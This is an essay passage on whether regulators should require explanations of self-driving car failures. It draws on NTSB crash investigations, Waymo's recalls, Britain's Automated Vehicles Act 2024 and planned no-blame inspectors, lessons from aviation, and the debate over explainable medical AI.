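The Mountain View crash, which involved driver assistance, supports the point about recurrence. The NTSB's explanation was too vague for an engineer to predict where else a Tesla would leave its lane. But the engineer mainly needs to know which conditions trigger the error, and can look for them without understanding the network. In simulations by Yaacov and colleagues, engineers could find a few obstacles that reproduced a crash, then generate more failures by keeping those obstacles in place and varying everything else. However, the method needs a simulator that reproduces the failure, and nobody has shown that it works on a real street.

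Knowing the cause of a crash also does not guarantee that it won't happen again. After the 2016 Williston crash, the NTSB explained that Autopilot, a driver assistance system, was not designed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and it asked carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads. According to Sumwalt, Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to driver assistance systems because the driver decides where to use them. NHTSA said it would act if it saw a trend of defects. The NTSB's explanation was enough to prevent a similar crash, but nobody was required to act on it. Less than three years after Williston, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry at Delray Beach.

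Uber's repair after the Tempe crash suggests that engineers can check a repair without knowing what caused the failure. The company never publicly explained why its automated driving system kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg, but it changed the system's rules so that a wrong label did less harm, and engineers could test those rules directly.

An explanation would have helped testers check Waymo's freeway repair. In its recall filing, Waymo wrote that its ADS had ranked roadworks too low "and/or" failed to recognise them. If the cars had missed the cones, testers should vary the cones, the light and the weather. If the cars had ranked the roadworks too low, testers should add competing hazards, such as a lorry closing in from behind. Without knowing which it was, they have to do both and may run out of time or ideas. An explanation therefore allows fewer, better-targeted tests, but it can't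 replace testing because it may be wrong.

The argument about responsibility is the weakest of the three. The jury in the Benavides case could hold Tesla one-third responsible for a death involving driver assistance without knowing why any network gave its output. Legislators can also decide much of who is responsible before a crash happens. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes a British law of 2018 under which the insurer compensates anyone injured by a car that was driving itself. The insurer can limit its liability if somebody altered the car without permission or failed to install a required update. Under Britain's newer system, the organisation responsible for a car will also be named when the car is authorised, according to a UK government policy paper.

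These rules don't settle whether anyone deserves punishment, which depends largely on what people at the company knew and did. Investigators will learn that from emails and test records rather than from a neural network's weights.

Some people also want explanations because they think the public is owed them. Britain's Department for Transport asked for views on this in 2025, and its *summary of responses* (2026) reports that supporters of an explainability principle mostly cited public trust. They also feared that without such a principle, nobody could check whether the cars treat people fairly. But a regulator can check fairness by testing how a car behaves, for instance whether it notices someone in a wheelchair as early as someone on foot.

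The lack of an explanation for a fatal failure is a poor reason to keep a car off the road if the car would prevent many more deaths. It is still a real loss for a bereaved family, who may want to know why the car didn't detect their daughter and can't learn that from test results.

### What would count as an explanation?

A legal duty to explain failures would have to define an explanation, and existing standards leave that definition open to dispute. Priyadershi (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, searched four safety publications for clauses that call for explanatory evidence. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, treats explainability as a safety-related property and requires an analysis of causes and effects. But the standards specify the outcome, not the method. Priyadershi read "causal" strictly, as requiring a company to show what happens when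 the suspected cause is changed, but a company could read the same clause more loosely and submit a heat map.

Companies might well meet a loose requirement to explain failures with plausible stories. HealthExec describes the usual technique in its report on a paper about medical software by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues. Engineers fit a simple, readable formula that closely approximates the network's outputs, while the network still makes the decisions. The formula may be least accurate in the rare cases that cause crashes. Explanations can also make people less careful. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians using models that highlight explainability seem worse at catching the models' major errors.

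*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a system and make doctors who use it more accurate. Both effects are plausible, and they suggest judging an explanation by how well it predicts the system's behavior. If a carmaker blames a crash on faded lane markings, it should be able to predict at which of 50 other exits its cars will fail. A regulator can then test the prediction by sending a car to those exits.

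Britain has so far avoided the problem. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* of June 2025, the transport department called explainability "a core enabler of regulating AI safety" but proposed leaving it out of the principles for authorising self-driving cars, because it thought other parts of the regulatory system should cover it. The department expected explainability to help the regulator and no-blame investigators once the cars were in use. Of the 61 respondents to the question about this approach, 61 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The question also covered cyber security and driving without human monitoring, so these figures don't show how many would have accepted leaving out explainability alone.

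The department's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026) therefore lists ten principles about driving behaviour, such as responding to hazards early, and leaves explainability to be "dealt with elsewhere". The consultation ran until September (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*), and Parliament must approve the final text.

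### Do people explain themselves any better?

Opponents of requiring explanations point out that human drivers explain their own mistakes poorly. Rafaela Vasquez told investigators that she had been using her work tablet before the Tempe crash, but the tablet's data did not support this. Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle often say that they looked and saw nothing, and they may be telling the truth. Nobody can inspect a driver's brain to find out why they missed the motorcycle, yet states license millions of people after a short driving test. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar double standard in medicine, where intensive-care doctors admit patients partly on intuition and nobody demands a full account of their reasoning.

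The comparison with human drivers is only partly fair, because examiners already know a great deal about people that a driving test doesn't check. Someone who recognises a stop sign during the test will also recognise one with a sticker on it. Police and insurers know from a century of experience that drink, tiredness and youth make crashes more likely. A network can pass the same test and then fail in a way that no human would, so its pass is weaker evidence that it will drive safely in other conditions.

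People's errors are also mostly separate from one another, whereas a whole fleet can share a fault. Suppose a lorry has stopped on a motorway in low sun, and 1,000 drivers approach it one after another. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of missing it, about one of them will. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same software, which has a one in 1,000 chance of missing the lorry in that morning's glare. The average number of failures is the same, but on most mornings every car stops, and on a rare one they may all fail. Some respondents to the British department warned of this, saying that automated cars might be "consistently wrong" in certain scenarios.

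One advantage of a shared fault is that a company can correct it in every car at about the same time. Whether the fleet is safer than human drivers therefore depends partly on how soon someone notices a fault and how quickly the cars can stop operating. A regulator can demand proof of both without asking how the network works.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for accepting opaque systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is still immature, so doctors often choose treatments because trials show that they work. Theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, and rigorous testing can be a more reliable guide. He concludes that using an opaque system that performs well in such tests is not very different from ordinary medical practice.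 *Black-box assisted medical decisions* opposes the straightforward use of such systems but treats London's argument as the best objection to its view. It repeats two of his examples, aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, which steadies mood for reasons researchers still can't explain.

But a drug stays the same after its trial, and human bodies work in much the same way from place to place. Software changes with every update, and its surroundings change too. A critic quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* points out that a trained model's results may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is likewise much larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco.

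Unlike most patients who take a medicine, pedestrians never agreed to share the road with an experimental car. Doctors who can't explain how lithium works still control its dangers by testing patients' blood regularly, because a dose only slightly too high is poisonous. The equivalent for a car would be strict operating limits and constant monitoring.

Before a new drug goes on sale, its maker normally has to run controlled trials and show the regulator the results, including the bad ones. Some respondents in Britain complained that the planned regulatory system for self-driving cars relies on safety cases written by manufacturers without enough independent scrutiny, and they compared this unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. London's argument for approving unexplained systems applies to those that have passed rigorous tests, so it does not support a company that chooses its own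 tests and keeps the results secret.

### What does delay cost?

If automated cars are safer than people, more people are injured and killed every month that regulators wait for an explanation. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. They now drive about 200 million miles a year, so if people drove those miles instead, there would be roughly 600 more injury crashes each year.

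That is a strong argument against taking Waymo's cars off ordinary streets until someone can explain their networks. The argument is much weaker for a company without a record, because nobody yet knows whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose a new fleet would drive a billion miles a year, over which human drivers would cause about 12 deaths. Approval would prevent six deaths a year if the cars are twice as safe as human drivers, but add 12 if they are half as safe. A regulator that had to choose between full approval and none should approve the fleet only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the cars were twice as safe rather than half as safe.

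The British department used the argument about delay to support its proposal to hold cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver. It said a higher standard would probably postpone the safety benefits. It cited Waymo's American record but added that other companies might do worse.

Requiring explainable systems could also lead to more deaths if it forced companies to use simpler, less accurate networks. For this reason, some writers on medicine have called the preference for interpretable systems a possible "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* accepts that some explainable models perform worse and recommends deciding case by case. For a car, that would mean comparing two working systems on the same streets, and no regulator has published such a comparison.

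### Approval with conditions

Regulators have options between demanding a full explanation and trusting the company. Most serious proposals would allow a car to operate without an explanation of its trained models, but with conditions attached.

One option is to approve a system on the basis of a safety case, the approach the United Nations vehicle forum took in its new regulation. Several industry respondents in Britain preferred this to comparisons with human drivers. A safety case requires engineers to explain why a wrong output should not lead to a crash, which they can usually do. Its value depends on whether someone outside the company can challenge it.

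Sumwalt and the NTSB have pressed for limits on where a system can operate, and the British draft similarly says that cars should drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The BlueCruise crashes, which involved driver assistance, show that a limit can fail to address the danger. Ford restricted the roads on which the system could be used but allowed speeds at which the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles. A regulator doesn't need to know why a system fails to set the right limit, but it does need to know what the system can't do.

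Others want more openness after something goes wrong. Senators Markey and Blumenthal, along with Consumer Reports, have asked for fuller crash data, and the NTSB has asked for better recorders. These proposals would make the other conditions easier to enforce, but by themselves they work only after a crash or a near miss.

The remaining option is to widen permission in stages, as California does with its separate permits for testing and public service. In Britain, the transport department's December 2025 consultation, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, says a permit for a passenger service may specify the areas, vehicles and period it covers. Once the full regulatory system is in force, the regulator will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. It could also suspend one temporarily while it investigates.

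To estimate what introducing taxis in stages can achieve, suppose an unknown fault causes a serious crash once every million miles, each taxi drives 100 miles a day, and engineers need ten days after the first crash to find the fault and stop the cars.

| Taxis | Miles in six months | Chance that the fault causes a crash in that time | Average further crashes before the cars stop |
|---|---|---|---|
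| 50 | 0.9 million | 59% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 9 million | Over 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 90 million | Practically certain | 5 |

A fleet of 50 taxis does little damage, but it has a 41 percent chance of finishing its six months without revealing the fault. A company that jumped from 50 taxis to 5,000 could then have several serious crashes in under two weeks. The middle stage would almost certainly reveal the fault with a tenth of the damage.

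Staged approval works only if each stage includes the conditions that matter and the software stays roughly the same. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a software update, long after the fleet had passed its early stages. To catch a fault like that, a regulator would have to apply the stages to major updates as well as to companies. The trial would also have to run during the school term, because a few cars driving in the holidays would meet hardly any school buses.

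### What transfers from aviation?

Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders with standardised data, which investigators can often read without relying on the manufacturer's account. Investigators in most countries follow Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, under which the purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in all and long before the inquiries were finished. The grounding lasted 20 months.

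Aviation regulators have also let an aircraft return to service without a full explanation of its failures. In January 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after batteries overheated on two aircraft, with no deaths. Nobody could establish what had made the cells fail. In April, the agency approved a redesign that put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside. Boeing had made a battery failure much less dangerous without knowing its cause, as Uber later did with its system's wrong labels. But engineers can test a steel box against the worst fire a battery can produce, and they have no comparable way to contain every mistake a perception network might make.

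Recorders would be the easiest practice to transfer to cars, because the necessary data already exists and the obstacles are legal and commercial. Grounding also transfers well to robotaxis, because a company can call them in within hours. Grounding privately owned cars is harder, though a regulator could have the maker switch off the automated feature and leave the owner to drive.

No-blame inquiry is harder to carry over from aviation to self-driving cars. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because they expect to be protected from punishment, and airlines gain when everyone learns from a fault. Self-driving car companies compete on their software and treat its failures as trade secrets. There are also far too many road crashes to investigate each one as thoroughly as an airliner crash.

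Aviation's way of certifying software does not transfer to a trained model. Developers of the most critical flight software are expected to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for a network's weights. The system that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX followed written rules, so engineers could explain exactly why it acted once investigators had the recordings. Investigators can explain aviation failures partly because the industry has kept trained models out of its most critical controls.

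### Britain's no-blame inspectors

Britain plans to bring part of the aviation model to its roads. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. They must try to find the cause but may not determine blame. The transport department intends to model the inspectors on the branches that already investigate air, rail and marine accidents.

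| | NTSB | Britain's planned inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Position | An independent agency outside the transport department | Civil servants whom the transport secretary appoints |
| Cases | Any road crash it chooses, including those with driver assistance | Only incidents involving an authorised self-driving vehicle |
| Manufacturer's role | Can join the fact-finding as a party | Must supply evidence on demand; the Act creates no party system |
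| Police | Must share the results of their own investigation | Must share evidence, and may have to let an inspector interview a witness first |
| Result | A probable cause, which the board usually adopts in public | A report to the transport secretary, with rules on publication still to come |
| Use in court | Federal law bars the report from suits for damages | Regulations will decide |

Neither body can punish anyone or enforce its recommendations, but both can examine events in which nobody was hurt, as the NTSB did when a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin.

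The most obvious weakness is that the transport secretary will authorise the cars, appoint the inspectors and receive their reports. An inspector who found that the government had authorised a dangerous car would be criticising the minister in charge. The department promises regulations to protect the inspectors' independence, and Britain's air accident branch has long been part of the same department. The NTSB also began inside the US transport department, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975.

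The department also plans a "firewall" between the inspectors and the regulator that punishes companies. The regulator could not obtain the inspectors' evidence and would have to collect its own. Engineers might then speak more frankly about a mistake, knowing their words would not lead to a fine. But the firewall would duplicate work and might make investigations less open. The Act makes it a crime for inspectors to disclose what they obtain unless the law authorises it, whereas the NTSB puts much of its evidence in a public docket.

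People have a legal reason to be frank with inspectors, since anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in response to an inspector's formal demand can go to prison for up to two years. Cruise's staff let officials believe they had heard everything about the San Francisco crash, but would have had good reason to mention the dragging if an inspector had asked.

The limit on which cases inspectors can investigate could matter more than either of these. A car with driver assistance is not an authorised self-driving vehicle, so British inspectors could not use these powers to investigate a crash like those in Williston, Mountain View or Philadelphia unless a self-driving vehicle was also involved. Far more cars have driver assistance than can drive themselves, and the NTSB learned much of what it knows about inattentive drivers from those crashes.

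The inspectors don't exist yet. The published text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on their purpose as "prospective", meaning it is not in force. The consultation about them closed on 5 March 2026, according to the Welsh Government (2025).

### Medical software and other opaque systems

Writers on medical software have had much the same argument about systems that read scans or predict patients' outcomes. London concludes that doctors should care more about tested accuracy than about explanations. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* adds that people can give reasons for a prognosis but may be less accurate than software, so a hospital may have to choose between explanations and accuracy. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* objects that how much understanding we require should depend on the tool. Patients may take some pills at home, but only specialists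 may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that someone has to control. Self-driving cars are much more like radiography machines than pills in this respect.

Some lessons from driving should carry over to medical software. A hospital could record what its software saw and recommended, introduce it on one ward first, and name the person who can switch it off. Relying on a doctor to catch the software's errors is risky, because people supervise badly when a system is usually right, as the crashes with driver assistance showed.

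Waymo's record now justifies confidence in its cars, but it would be a mistake to extend that confidence to AI systems for medical diagnosis. A crash is an obvious harm and usually happens within seconds of the error, whereas a missed tumour may not come to light for years. Cars repeat similar manoeuvres millions of times, while many medical conditions are rare. There are also good figures for how often human drivers crash on the same streets, but hospitals seldom have a reliable count of how often their doctors are wrong.

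In some uses, acting on the software's output can hide its errors. If a program predicts that further treatment of a patient is futile, and the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the prediction looks correct even though the patient might have lived. To check such predictions, a hospital would need cases in which doctors continued treatment despite them, and an ethical way to get those cases. Explanations also matter more here than in a car, because disputes over withdrawing treatment often arise when families don't know the real reason for it.
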